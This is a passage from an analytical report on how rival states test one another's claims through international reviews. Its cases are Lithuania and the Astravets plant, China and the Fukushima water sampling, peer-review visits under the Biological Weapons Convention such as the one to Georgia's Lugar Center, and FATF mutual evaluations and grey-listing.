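The stress test is harder to explain this way. Lithuania had asked for one in January 2017, its own regulator took part, and the results were mostly good. Afterwards Lithuania complained less about who had set the questions and more about whether Belarus had acted on the findings, so the better review did have some effect. But its central demand was still that the plant stop running, even after ENSREG found that most of the recommendations had been implemented. A review of one plant could hardly settle Budrys's doubts,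 which extend to Rosatom's plants in general, and no review can change how close the reactors are to Vilnius.

Lithuania readily believed the Espoo findings but doubted favourable reports. That is weak evidence about whether it was open-minded, since even an open-minded rival would give more weight to an adverse finding that the host had tried to prevent than to a favourable report.

Public statements are a poor guide to what a government believes. Lithuania had already refused the plant's electricity and was pressing Belarus for further improvements, and admitting it felt reassured would have weakened both policies. Its experts may well have privately lowered their estimate of the danger after 2018, but with so many people living near the plant, even a small remaining risk could justify the same demands.

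On balance, weak evidence explains most of Lithuania's response in 2017, while fixed interests and distrust of Rosatom probably explain more of it after 2021. Belarus could have tested this by inviting the site-selection review that Lithuania had asked for. If Lithuania had dismissed a favourable result, it would have been much easier to argue that Lithuania had already made up its mind. Belarus has another opportunity with the third reactor, and refusing such a review would be somewhat harder to excuse this time, because Belarus has not yet signed the contract. In its September letter, VATESI asked which IAEA safety missions Belarus is planning.

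## China and the review of Japan's Fukushima water release

China distrusted both Japan's plan to release water from Fukushima Daiichi into the sea and the IAEA review that approved it. Unlike Lithuania at Astravets, China was eventually able to collect its own evidence, because Japan let Chinese scientists take samples. China then partly reopened its market to Japanese seafood. Less than five months later, it closed the market again during a quarrel about Taiwan, although nobody had announced a bad result.

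### The water and the decision to release it

Since the 2011 accident, TEPCO has pumped water through the wrecked reactors to cool the melted fuel. That water picks up radioactive material, as do the rain and groundwater that leak into the buildings. A filtering plant called the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS) removes most of the radioactive material, and TEPCO stores the treated water in tanks, which held more than 1.3 million tonnes by 2023.

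The filters can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it is part of the water molecules. TEPCO therefore dilutes the treated water with seawater before releasing it. According to People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026), the October 2026 batch was about 7,800 tonnes and contained roughly 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). That is about 180,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO would have to dilute the batch about 120 times to get below its limit of 1,500.

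Japan's government decided in April 2021 to release the Fukushima water into the sea, and expects the releases to take decades. Japan calls the water "treated", while China calls it "nuclear-contaminated".

### The review Japan asked for

Japan requested the IAEA review after announcing its decision to discharge the water. Under the terms of reference that Japan and the IAEA signed in July 2021, the reviewers were to judge whether the discharge would be consistent with the IAEA's safety standards. They did not have to judge whether Japan should have kept the water in tanks or disposed of it another way. As at Astravets, the host had settled the most disputed question before the reviewers arrived.

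Within those limits, this review was far more thorough than the five days of meetings in Minsk. It assessed the safety of the plan and the work of Japan's regulator, and it included independent sampling and analysis. The IAEA set up a task force of its own staff and outside experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and Russia. The outside experts served as individuals and gave advice, so the conclusions were the IAEA's and did not need the experts' unanimous consent. Between September 2021 and July 2023, the IAEA sent five missions to Japan and published six technical reports.

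The sampling began in March 2022, when the IAEA "observed and facilitated" the collection of treated water from tanks at the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds Fukushima water sampling meets requirements*. Several laboratories then measured the same water separately and compared their figures. The IAEA published the results in May 2023 and said they gave confidence that TEPCO could measure accurately. Such a comparison is a good way to catch a laboratory that misreports a sample, but it can't show that water in the other tanks is similar.

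The IAEA issued its main report on 4 July 2023. It concluded that Japan's approach was consistent with international safety standards and that the discharge, as planned, would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". The IAEA also said it would have to revisit many technical topics once the releases began and would keep a presence at the plant. According to JAIF, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told Japan's prime minister that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of the policy.

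### China's objections

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded the same day. Its spokesperson pointed out that the IAEA had acted at Japan's request and said that the agency's report should not become a "shield" or "greenlight" for the discharge (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the IAEA's Releasing of a Comprehensive Report*, 2023). The spokesperson argued that the IAEA, because of its limited mandate, had not reviewed whether the discharge was justified, whether the filters would work in the long term, or whether Japan's data were authentic and accurate.

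Two days later, China Daily (2023) quoted a Chinese official as saying that the laboratories had compared only a small number of samples, all of which Japan had collected by itself, and that the other information the IAEA assessed came only from Japan. In September the Chinese embassy in Tokyo denied reports that China had refused to join the IAEA's monitoring. It said nobody had invited China to take part in the laboratory comparison, and that the world could not trust data from a country that was monitoring itself, according to CGTN (2023).

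China was right that the IAEA's mandate did not cover alternatives, because Japan had asked only whether its chosen plan was safe. China's complaint about the samples was partly right. If TEPCO's staff drew the water while IAEA staff watched, then Japan did collect the samples, but under observation. Still, a rival that suspected Japan of choosing its best tanks would not have learned much from a few samples, however well the laboratories measured them. Anyone who doubted the IAEA's judgement of Japan could also have pointed to the agency's 2007 review, which found Japan's nuclear regulator independent enough.

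The ministry also complained that the report did not fully reflect the experts' views and that some of them disagreed with the conclusion. Since the experts were only advisers, both claims could be true without making the conclusion wrong.

Other parts of the statement suggest that no report would have satisfied China. The spokesperson accused Japan of using the Pacific as a "sewer" to save money and of breaking its obligations under the law of the sea. The spokesperson added that "no matter what the report says," Japan would still be releasing millions of tonnes of the water. Better measurements would not answer this objection, because it is to the release itself. A review in 2023 also could not have established how well the filters would work in the 2040s.

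But the statement ended with a request that Japan could grant. China asked for a long-term international monitoring system that included Japan's neighbours.

### The ban and the agreement to share sampling

Japan began the releases on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day, calling the ban a temporary emergency precaution. The ban came too early to be a response to measurements of the discharge's effects. Russia later followed with its own ban.

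The ban was expensive for Japan. China had been its largest foreign market for marine products, buying ¥87.1 billion worth in 2022, or 22.5% of the total, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*. In 2024 China bought ¥6.1 billion worth, all of it non-food goods such as pearls and koi carp.

In September 2024 the two governments announced an agreement on the discharge. *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the terms. Japan would ensure that China and other interested countries could take part "substantively" in long-term monitoring under the IAEA, including by taking their own samples and comparing laboratory results. Once they were taking part, China would start adjusting its restrictions "based on scientific evidence" and gradually resume imports.

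Japan had not wanted to link the ban to wider access. The Independent reports that it had called the ban unscientific and demanded that China end it at once. Losing the Chinese market probably did more than the argument about evidence to persuade Japan to widen access. But the ban did not give China a right of inspection. Grossi said the agreement built on the IAEA's existing sampling, and the visits still took place with Japan's consent, at times that Japan had helped arrange.

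The IAEA took the first seawater samples under the new arrangement in October 2024, using experts who were already in Japan for another laboratory comparison. Larger rounds followed:

| Date | What the visitors sampled | Where the visiting experts came from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Seawater near the plant | China, South Korea, Switzerland |
| September 2025 | Seawater near the plant, flounder | China, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea, Switzerland |
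| February 2026 | Seafood landed at Iwaki, in Fukushima prefecture | China, Russia, South Korea, Switzerland |
| Autumn 2026 | Treated water at the plant, just after dilution | China, Russia, South Korea, Switzerland |

Grossi joined the scientists working from a boat in February 2025, according to the IAEA. *Additional Measures under the IAEA framework* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the September 2025 round, and the Egyptian news site El Balad reported the most recent round.

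These rounds answered part of China's complaint about whose samples the laboratories tested. In September 2025 the visiting experts took part in collecting the seawater and helped select the fish from the local catch. Choosing a sample can matter more than measuring it, since a host that wants to mislead can give uncontaminated fish to a laboratory that will measure them accurately. But the visitors came only a few times a year and on arranged dates, unlike the engineers who made unannounced backchecks in Gujarat. Between visits, other countries still had to rely on the IAEA's staff at the plant, who test batches of the water before TEPCO releases them.

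Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA confirms Fukushima water safety* reports that measurements by laboratories in China, France, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland were consistent with the conclusions of the 2023 report. 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026) reports that ten institutions measured the same September 2025 samples of seawater and flounder, and that nearly all their figures agreed, though one Russian laboratory's tritium result was an outlier.

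The outlier may well have been an ordinary error, but it shows why shared samples are useful. When ten laboratories measure the same water, a falsely low figure from the host or a falsely high one from a hostile visitor would stand out. But the method is slow. The IAEA published these results on 28 October 2026, more than 13 months after the experts collected the samples.

### Trade reopens and closes again

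On 29 June 2025 China partly lifted its ban on Japanese seafood. Its customs authority said that long-term international monitoring and China's own sampling had found nothing abnormal, according to TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan*. Exporters had to provide Japanese certificates of radiation testing, and seafood from ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, remained banned. China had banned seafood from those ten before the water release, so the decision mostly restored the restrictions of early 2023.

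Trade resumed slowly because Japanese processing plants had to register with China again. The first shipment, six tonnes of frozen scallops from Hokkaido, left on 5 November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Imposes Additional Retaliation, Halts Japanese Seafood Imports*.

Two days later Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using Japanese forces. China demanded that she retract the remark. On 19 November, news broke that China was halting the imports again. It did so by refusing to process further registrations, according to Adnkronos' *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025).

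China gave more than one reason for suspending imports of Japanese seafood. It told Japan through diplomatic channels that it needed to monitor the water further, according to Kyodo's sources in The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute* (2025). It also maintained that Japan had not supplied adequate food safety documents, according to Caixin Global's *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* (2025). A foreign ministry spokesperson said more bluntly that "under the current circumstances" Japanese seafood would find no market in China even if it arrived.

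None of these reasons was an unfavourable measurement. The ministry had promised on 7 November to restrict imports immediately if it detected any risk, but it reported none before the halt. The most recent IAEA task force report, from September, had reaffirmed the favourable findings of 2023, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA report confirms safety of discharged Fukushima water*.

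A year later the two governments were still at odds. The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026) reports that Takaichi and Xi shook hands at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 but held no formal talks. By then China had added restrictions on exports of minerals that Japanese industry needs. Neither side appears to have announced a resumption of the seafood trade. In August the head of Japan's national fisheries federation said that some countries still restricted Japanese seafood and that his members' lost markets had not fully recovered, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026).

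The sampling continued regardless. Chinese representatives helped choose the seafood samples in February 2026, and the IAEA published another set of consistent results on 27 November, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026), a computer-generated news summary.

### Did the samples persuade China?

Up to the summer of 2025, China looks like a rival that accepted evidence once it could collect its own. It rejected a review based on Japan's samples and said what monitoring it wanted instead. When Japan agreed to something close to that, China sent scientists, reported that their results were normal and let some of the trade resume. The partial reopening came four months after the seawater sampling of February 2025, a plausible interval for testing samples and making a decision.

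The dates also fit a diplomatic explanation. The reopening came while Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor, was prime minister. The two countries were getting on better and were discussing a return of Japanese beef to the Chinese market. China was also in a tariff fight with the United States that year, which gave it another reason to improve relations with its neighbours. If Beijing had decided to drop the ban for reasons like these, the samples would have let it do so without admitting that the ban had been a mistake.

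The reversal in November is much harder to explain by evidence. Relations between the governments had changed within days, with no change in the measurements. A manager at a Japanese food company in China told the Jiji news agency that Beijing was using fishery products as a "political diplomatic card", according to The Nation's *15 years on*. He was not a neutral witness, because his company had suffered from Chinese policy, but the timing supports his claim.

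The samples may still have been useful. A government can believe that fish are safe and still refuse to buy them, so trade policy is a poor measure of what China's experts think. Their laboratory figures are a better measure, and they agreed with the other countries' figures in reports published during the worst of the dispute.

China's public admission that it had found nothing abnormal also counts as evidence under the likelihood test, because it weakened the case for China's own ban. Terman and Voeten's work on human rights reviews suggests that praise means more when it comes from a critic, and Japan could hardly have invited a less friendly reviewer than a Chinese laboratory. Other countries worried about the water can reasonably give the laboratory's results more weight than another favourable IAEA report.

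The results may also have limited what China could plausibly claim. In 2023 it could say that nobody independent had checked the water. In 2025, after its own customs authority had reported normal samples, it asked for more monitoring and documents but did not claim that the water had failed a test. Its state media were still writing about "nuclear-contaminated wastewater" in October 2026, though, so the samples seem to have had little effect on what the Chinese public hears.

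Japan's water release is easier to check than most things rivals worry about. Tritium is measurable, several laboratories can test the same seawater sample, and China can test the open Pacific without Japan's permission. Japan also gave away few secrets by letting foreigners sample water it was about to release into a shared ocean. A rival that wanted to know whether a state was hiding a dangerous weakness in its software or military planning would have nothing as easy to sample and test.

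### South Korea's separate visit

South Korea reached a favourable conclusion two years before China eased its ban. In May 2023 the South Korean government sent 21 experts, led by the head of its nuclear regulator, to Fukushima. They inspected the equipment and questioned TEPCO but took no water samples. A South Korean institute had already measured treated water in the IAEA's first laboratory comparison, to which China said it had not been invited. On 7 July, three days after the IAEA report, the South Korean government announced that the release would meet international standards if Japan kept to its plan.

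South Korea's acceptance of the result may not show that access persuades. The country had sent its own people and had its own laboratory figures, but President Yoon Suk Yeol had spent that spring repairing relations with Japan, and a hostile verdict would have damaged them. The opposition, led by Lee Jae-myung, had the same evidence and campaigned against the release. Protesters rallied in Seoul on 1 July, and China Daily was still describing concern there after the IAEA reported.

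South Korea had both access and friendly relations with Japan, so its decision can't show which mattered more. But it does show that a seafood ban reveals little about a government's view of the water. Yoon's government publicly accepted that the release would be safe, yet it kept South Korea's 2013 ban on seafood from Fukushima and seven nearby prefectures. It still had to deal with voters who didn't want to eat the fish.

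## Peer review in place of inspection under the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the tritium in seawater, a government's plans for a collection of dangerous germs can't be measured. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors and no procedure for verifying that members comply. In the 1990s governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

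The members rely instead on yearly declarations about their laboratories, defence research and laws. In 2023, 54% of members submitted one, according to *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. The small UN office that supports the convention has no mandate to assess the declarations, and some of them are not public.

### The French proposal

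France's *A peer review mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2011) suggested adding invited reviews. A state would request a review of itself, agree the scope, and decide whether to publish the report and how to follow it up. Possible subjects included national laws, biosecurity and codes of conduct for scientists. France thought the reviews would "presumably not encompass" Articles I and II, which contain the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons.

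Yet they also expected the reviews to "help allay any doubts" about non-compliance. That would be hard for a review that does not cover the ban, because a state could have excellent rules for handling anthrax in hospitals while running a secret military programme that ignored them.

Governments have held six exercises since then, which Espona compares:

| Host | Outside participants | What they examined | Reported result |
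|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 | Nine countries, including China, India and the United States | Presentations, two laboratories | Useful for openness, though some participants preferred formal verification |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, 2015 | Only one another | One another's declarations, five sites | Adequate biosafety standards in all three |
| Germany, 2016 | 21 countries | A military microbiology institute in Munich | Activities consistent with the ban |
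| Morocco, 2017 | Ten countries, including China | Presentations, five institutions | Advice on laws and a national programme |
| Georgia, 2018 | 17 countries | The Lugar Center, a public health laboratory | Nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2022 | Five countries, several international bodies | Documents, presentations | Advice on a draft biosafety law |

In the 2015 exercise, experts from the three countries read one another's declarations and then visited the laboratories to check the descriptions. In Munich, ten visitors toured the institute while ten others monitored the exercise. The visitors could interview staff, ask to see documents and submit written questions. By then the reviews had moved well beyond the subjects France had listed, although the host still set the terms. Germany wanted to know whether a visit could show what a military laboratory was doing,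 and two years later Georgia invited visitors mainly to demonstrate that it was obeying the ban.

Morocco is the best example of improvement. A year after its review, Moroccan and American officials held a seminar to turn the recommendations into an action plan. But Espona found it unclear whether hosts generally fill the gaps that reviewers find.

Members disagree about the value of these exercises. The governments behind the Georgian visit called them "valuable tools to increase confidence in compliance". Iran had warned in 2013 that peer review might create "a false sense of assurance", and Cuba doubted that it could assess compliance, given its "completely voluntary nature". China, which had sent experts to France and Morocco, said voluntary measures should contribute to "rather than hinder" a binding verification protocol. Even supporters accept part of this criticism, and Georgia and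 Germany wrote that the visits are "no substitute for verification".

### Russia's case against the Lugar Center

The Lugar Center, on the outskirts of Georgia's capital, Tbilisi, detects disease outbreaks and keeps the national collection of dangerous bacteria and viruses. The United States helped build it at a cost of about $100 million and named it after Senator Richard Lugar. Georgia now owns and runs it, but the US Army's Walter Reed research institute is a tenant, and nine American military staff worked there at the time of the visit.

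Russia had been accusing the centre for years. In July 2013 the head of Russia's consumer protection agency said the centre had "a powerful offensive potential", according to Civil.ge, a Georgian news site. The most serious accusation came in October 2018. Civil.ge's *Russian military press bio-warfare claims, refuse to visit “suspect” Tbilisi facility* reports that Major-General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's biological defence troops, endorsed a claim that 73 people had died in experiments there. The claim came from a former Georgian security minister who had fled to Moscow after investigators implicated him in an assassination attempt. Kirillov also said the centre's Georgian staff could not see the Americans' documents.

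Georgia had already invited every member of the convention, including Russia, to visit that November. Russia's foreign ministry refused, calling the visit "a propaganda seminar". Five weeks before the visit, Russia also sent a diplomatic note criticising a peer review exercise, presumably this one, for creating "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency".

### What the visitors saw

The visit took place on 14 and 15 November 2018. According to Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), 19 experts and diplomats and three observers took part. The German foreign ministry offered to pay for travel, which helped countries such as Mali and Uganda attend. The team chose a Malaysian defence official as its leader. It included a representative of the United States, whose army was working in the building under review.

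*Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) describes the two-day visit. Lentzos, from King's College London, was the team's civil society observer. On the first day the visitors toured every laboratory except the high-containment one, which handles germs that can cause serious or fatal disease. Four visitors with the right training spent three hours there the next morning. The others inspected the warehouses, the incinerator and the administrative building, including the Americans' offices, and found every door open. Visitors also asked for and received safety records, committee minutes and sample forms.

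The team found that the floor areas, staff numbers and types of germs matched what Georgia had told it. It concluded that it had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with" peaceful purposes.

The written rules were more restrictive than the tour. Staff could limit access case by case. Only the escorts could take photographs, and the hosts kept the pictures. The hosts could suggest changes to the summary to protect national interests, and Georgia controlled its distribution. In practice, the visitors wrote their report without the hosts present. They had no real disagreements but spent nearly three hours on 11 paragraphs because they knew that governments would use the text politically. Georgia's deputy foreign minister had already told reporters that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda".

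Lentzos judged the visit "exemplary" and thought it had increased the participating states' confidence. She worried mainly that formal interviews, written questions and requests for map coordinates made the method look too much like an inspection. That worry makes sense if the aim is to help willing hosts and avoid misleading the public. But a suspicious reader would want more of this formality, because written answers and photographs leave a record that someone can check later.

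### Russia's response

A week after the visit, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed it. According to TASS's *Russia expects US, Georgia to clarify Lugar Center's activities*, she complained that the published statement was unsigned and named neither the experts nor their organisations. She also claimed that the guests had apparently not asked why an American military unit was there or what it was researching.

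Her first complaint was reasonable at the time, because Georgia and Germany did not publish the full report, with its list of the countries that took part, until 3 December. But she was wrong to suggest that the visitors had ignored the Americans. They had toured the American laboratory, questioned its staff and heard about its projects, which included work on respiratory infections, stomach bugs and mosquitoes. A Russian expert on the team could have asked harder questions, and the rules required the summary to include any dissenting view.

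Russia's accusations did not change. A Russian senator quoted by TASS said Moscow formally asked for its own visit in June 2019 and received no clear answer. In May 2020 Georgia offered to host another multinational team that would include Russians, but ruled out a visit by Russia alone, according to the Georgian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the MFA of Georgia*. Xinhua's *Moscow says visit to US-funded disease lab in Georgia should not involve* (2020) reports that Russia wanted to come without any third party. Russia also demanded access to all the buildings and any document, according to InterPressNews' *Russian Foreign Ministry says Russian specialists should have access to all buildings*.

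Russia and Georgia were closer on access than they sounded, since the 2018 visitors had seen all the buildings and many documents. The harder disagreement was about witnesses. If only Russians and Georgians were present, each government could describe the visit as it liked, and nobody else could say which was telling the truth. Russia had a fair objection to sharing a team with the United States, but it could have proposed witnesses from neutral countries.

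Georgia also exaggerated when its foreign ministry claimed in 2020 that the experts' report had won "full approval and support" at the convention's meeting in December 2018. Russia and China were among those who commented when officials presented the visit there, and according to Lentzos, the points raised included the lack of a robust method and the risk of politically motivated conclusions. Iran had warned that a government might cite a voluntary visit as if the whole membership had certified the result, which is roughly what Georgia did.

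Russia rejected the visit before it happened, so its reaction is a poor measure of how good the evidence was. The visit was probably more useful to governments that had no fixed opinion. Iraq, Malaysia and Mali each sent someone and then co-sponsored the paper on the results. For such countries, Russia's refusal was also slight evidence that it did not really fear a weapons laboratory near its border, since a state that did would have had good reason to look inside. But such a state might still have stayed away to avoid lending credibility to a tour it expected to be staged.

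### Why a visit says little about intent

The convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same vial can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Scientists at the Lugar Center were studying plague bacteria in rodents and coronaviruses in bats, which helps track diseases that might spread to people. Someone designing a weapon might also want to know how strains of plague differ, and would need similar freezers, sequencing machines and protective equipment.

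Even if the visitors were right that everything they saw was suitable for peaceful research, they would therefore have learned little about whether all the work there was peaceful. A laboratory with a small, hidden weapons project would probably have looked much the same.

The visit was better evidence against a large programme. Industrial fermenters, machines for drying germs into fine powder and chambers for testing sprays are hard to explain in a diagnostic laboratory or to hide from people who walk through every room. The centre's animal facility was not in use for animal work. But Georgia had sent the invitations almost four months ahead, long enough to move small equipment or a few vials.

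The methods listed in the team's report did not include sampling, which China was later able to carry out at Fukushima. Samples from Tbilisi would also have been harder to interpret. The centre openly kept dangerous germs, so a trace of plague would have proved nothing, although an undeclared or altered strain would have been informative.

Evidence about intent has to come mostly from elsewhere, such as who pays for the research, who receives the results and whether scientists may publish them. The visitors got some of this evidence from budgets, publications and staff, who told them that the American unit did no classified work. They could not confirm this by looking around. They also could not use a tour in 2018 to test the claim that 73 people had died in earlier experiments, which would have required medical records and interviews with families.

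### Reciprocal visits in the 1990s

Russia, the United States and Britain had already tried visits in which each side both hosted and inspected. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme despite joining the convention. That September the three governments agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another and to allow sampling, interviews and video recording. American and British teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the other two countries.

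These visitors had strong reasons to look for faults, unlike the friendly governments that dominated the later peer reviews. But after the visits, Western officials still doubted that Russia had fully accounted for the Soviet programme, and Russian officials raised suspicions about the sites they had seen in the West. The three governments never agreed on access to military sites, where the most important evidence was likely to be, and the visits stopped.

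Reciprocity gives a host a reason to be open, because the host wants the same access in return. It also lets the host easily deflect an awkward question by asking one about the other side's laboratories. When the equipment's purpose is ambiguous, both sides can keep doing this indefinitely.

### Verification talks in 2026

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification was one of the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

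The group came closer in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of that session delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, including almost all the sub-paragraphs on what future verification discussions might cover. Agreeing on topics for discussion still falls far short of creating a team of inspectors, and even the agreed passages bind nobody unless the members accept the whole document.

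Some old disputes have continued in the drafting. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and that Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Russia also wants the group to consider its proposal on declaring overseas military laboratories, which could include the American unit in Tbilisi. It raised similar concerns in June 2022, when it repeated a set of questions to the United States and Ukraine under the convention's consultation procedure, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022).

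The working group's last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's chair wants decisions that the 2027 conference can put into effect immediately, because the conference after that is not until 2032.

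## Money-laundering reviews that acquired penalties: the Financial Action Task Force

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state can refuse to host a visit, or host one and ignore the advice, without any formal penalty. Governments have built a harsher system for money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income). The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and it now sets standards against laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its members review one another, much as nuclear operators do, but they commit to the reviews in advance and the FATF publishes the results. It can put a country with bad enough results on a public list that banks worldwide consult.

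### How a mutual evaluation works

The FATF calls these reviews mutual evaluations. Countries agree to host them periodically when they join the FATF or one of the regional bodies modelled on it (Institute for Financial Integrity, 2026), so a government does not decide afresh before each review. The plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, sets the order mainly by how long ago each country was last evaluated. The current round follows a six-year cycle, while earlier rounds lasted ten years on average (FATF, 2022).

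Assessors rate the country's laws and institutions as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the FATF's 40 recommendations. They also judge how well the system works in practice, rating its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the country convicts money launderers.

The team usually has five or six experts, mainly from other member states, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement. The FATF's president confirms the team, so the country under review can't simply choose friendly assessors. Under the procedures that the FATF (2022) published before the round began, every member has to supply assessors for other countries' evaluations or face penalties such as a payment towards the cost.

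Under the FATF's October 2024 procedures, the secretariat asks other governments before the visit about the country's risks and how well it has cooperated with them. A rival can therefore contribute evidence, such as a record of unanswered requests for help in tracing stolen money. An OSART mission has no comparable step.

About five months before the visit, the assessors send the country a first draft of their analysis of its laws. A month later the country supplies evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies. The country also helps the assessors decide which sectors deserve most attention, but they must still examine all 11 outcomes and should not leave out any sector completely. Belarus, by contrast, could exclude the choice of site from the IAEA's review at Astravets.

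The visit typically takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. The assessors should be able to meet a bank or a campaign group without officials present if they think officials would inhibit it. They leave the government a written summary of their preliminary findings.

At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary discusses the report. The country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors to discuss remaining disagreements. Reviewers from other countries check the work for quality and consistency, and every member receives the draft six weeks before the meeting. The plenary spends three or four hours on it, mostly on about five disputed issues. Members can change the text only by consensus, and the final report is the FATF's, not just the assessors'.

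The FATF normally publishes an evaluation within six weeks of the plenary adopting it. In October 2026 the plenary adopted evaluations of the United States and Mexico, which are due to be published in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. The working papers and internal discussions stay confidential. INPO could have adopted a similar compromise, letting outsiders read the rating but not the interviews.

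The host still has plenty of influence. It must prove that its system works, it supplies most of the evidence, and it may redact documents. But it can't easily stop the process by stalling, because if it misses its deadlines, the assessors can finish the report with the information they have.

### From a poor report to a public list

The FATF's first public list targeted countries outside its membership. In June 2000 it named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including Russia, Panama and the Bahamas. None of them had agreed to an FATF evaluation. The FATF had removed the last name from that list by the end of 2006. Today's lists can also include members, and countries are usually listed because of a poor evaluation.

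Under the October 2024 rules, which the FATF has since amended, the plenary refers a country to a special review group if its evaluation meets any of these conditions:

- The assessors rated it partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations.
- They gave it one of those ratings on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as making money laundering a crime and reporting suspicious transactions.
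- They rated its effectiveness low on at least six of the 11 outcomes.
- They rated its effectiveness low or moderate on at least nine outcomes, including at least two rated low.

The review group gives priority to FATF members, most high-income countries and countries with a money supply above $10 billion. A country under review then usually has a 12-month observation period to carry out the most important recommendations, or two years if it is one of the least developed countries. If it carries out all or nearly all of them, it never appears on a list.

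If it doesn't, the group draws up a new plan with deadlines and asks for a high-level political commitment. The FATF then publicly adds the country to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. To get off the list, the country has to complete the plan and host another team, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

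The black list, officially a "call for action", is for countries that won't commit to a plan or fail to make enough progress. The FATF first asks governments to make their banks run extra checks on business with a listed country, and may later call for countermeasures. In October 2026 it was calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

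Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) reports that the grey list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, when the FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco after two to four years on the list. At the same meeting it warned Vietnam that the FATF would consider further steps without tangible improvement by the next plenary, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*.

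Countries with less serious problems face similar pressure, but more slowly. The FATF (2022) gives them three years to fix their deficiencies. After that, the plenary can send a delegation to meet ministers, issue a public statement and eventually consider suspending a country's membership.

A government also can't escape review by refusing to take part. A country that stays outside the FATF and its regional bodies, or won't allow timely publication of its report, becomes subject to the review group anyway. According to the procedures, failure to publish "casts serious uncertainty" on compliance. Buyers in Grossman's apple market had to work out that silence was a bad sign, but FATF members have written that suspicion into the rules, which helps when outsiders are too trusting or too busy to reach it themselves.

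### Who imposes the cost

Grey-listing a country doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing business there. American banks' legal duties come from American law, and according to the National Law Review, grey-listing does not by itself require them to run extra checks on every customer with a connection to the country.

Many banks react to a listing anyway. An international payment often passes through a correspondent bank, which holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf. The correspondent may earn little from a small country's banks and could face heavy penalties if one of them was moving criminal money. Once the country is listed, demanding more paperwork or closing the account can look cheaper.

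The reaction may also be partly automatic. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, explains that many banks and payment companies build country-risk categories into their compliance software. They typically update these only when the FATF issues its official statement, and the update can trigger stricter monitoring or lower limits on the bank's exposure.

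Investors, too, can use the list as a quick guide to a country they haven't studied. An insurer that charged a badly run nuclear plant a higher premium would play much the same role.

### How large the cost is

The effect of listing is hard to estimate because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which might lose investment anyway. Banks may also react before the listing, since the evaluation takes a long time and its results are public. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), reviews earlier studies by Kudrle (2009), Balakina and colleagues (2016), Collin and colleagues (2016) and Morse (2019), whose results vary a great deal.

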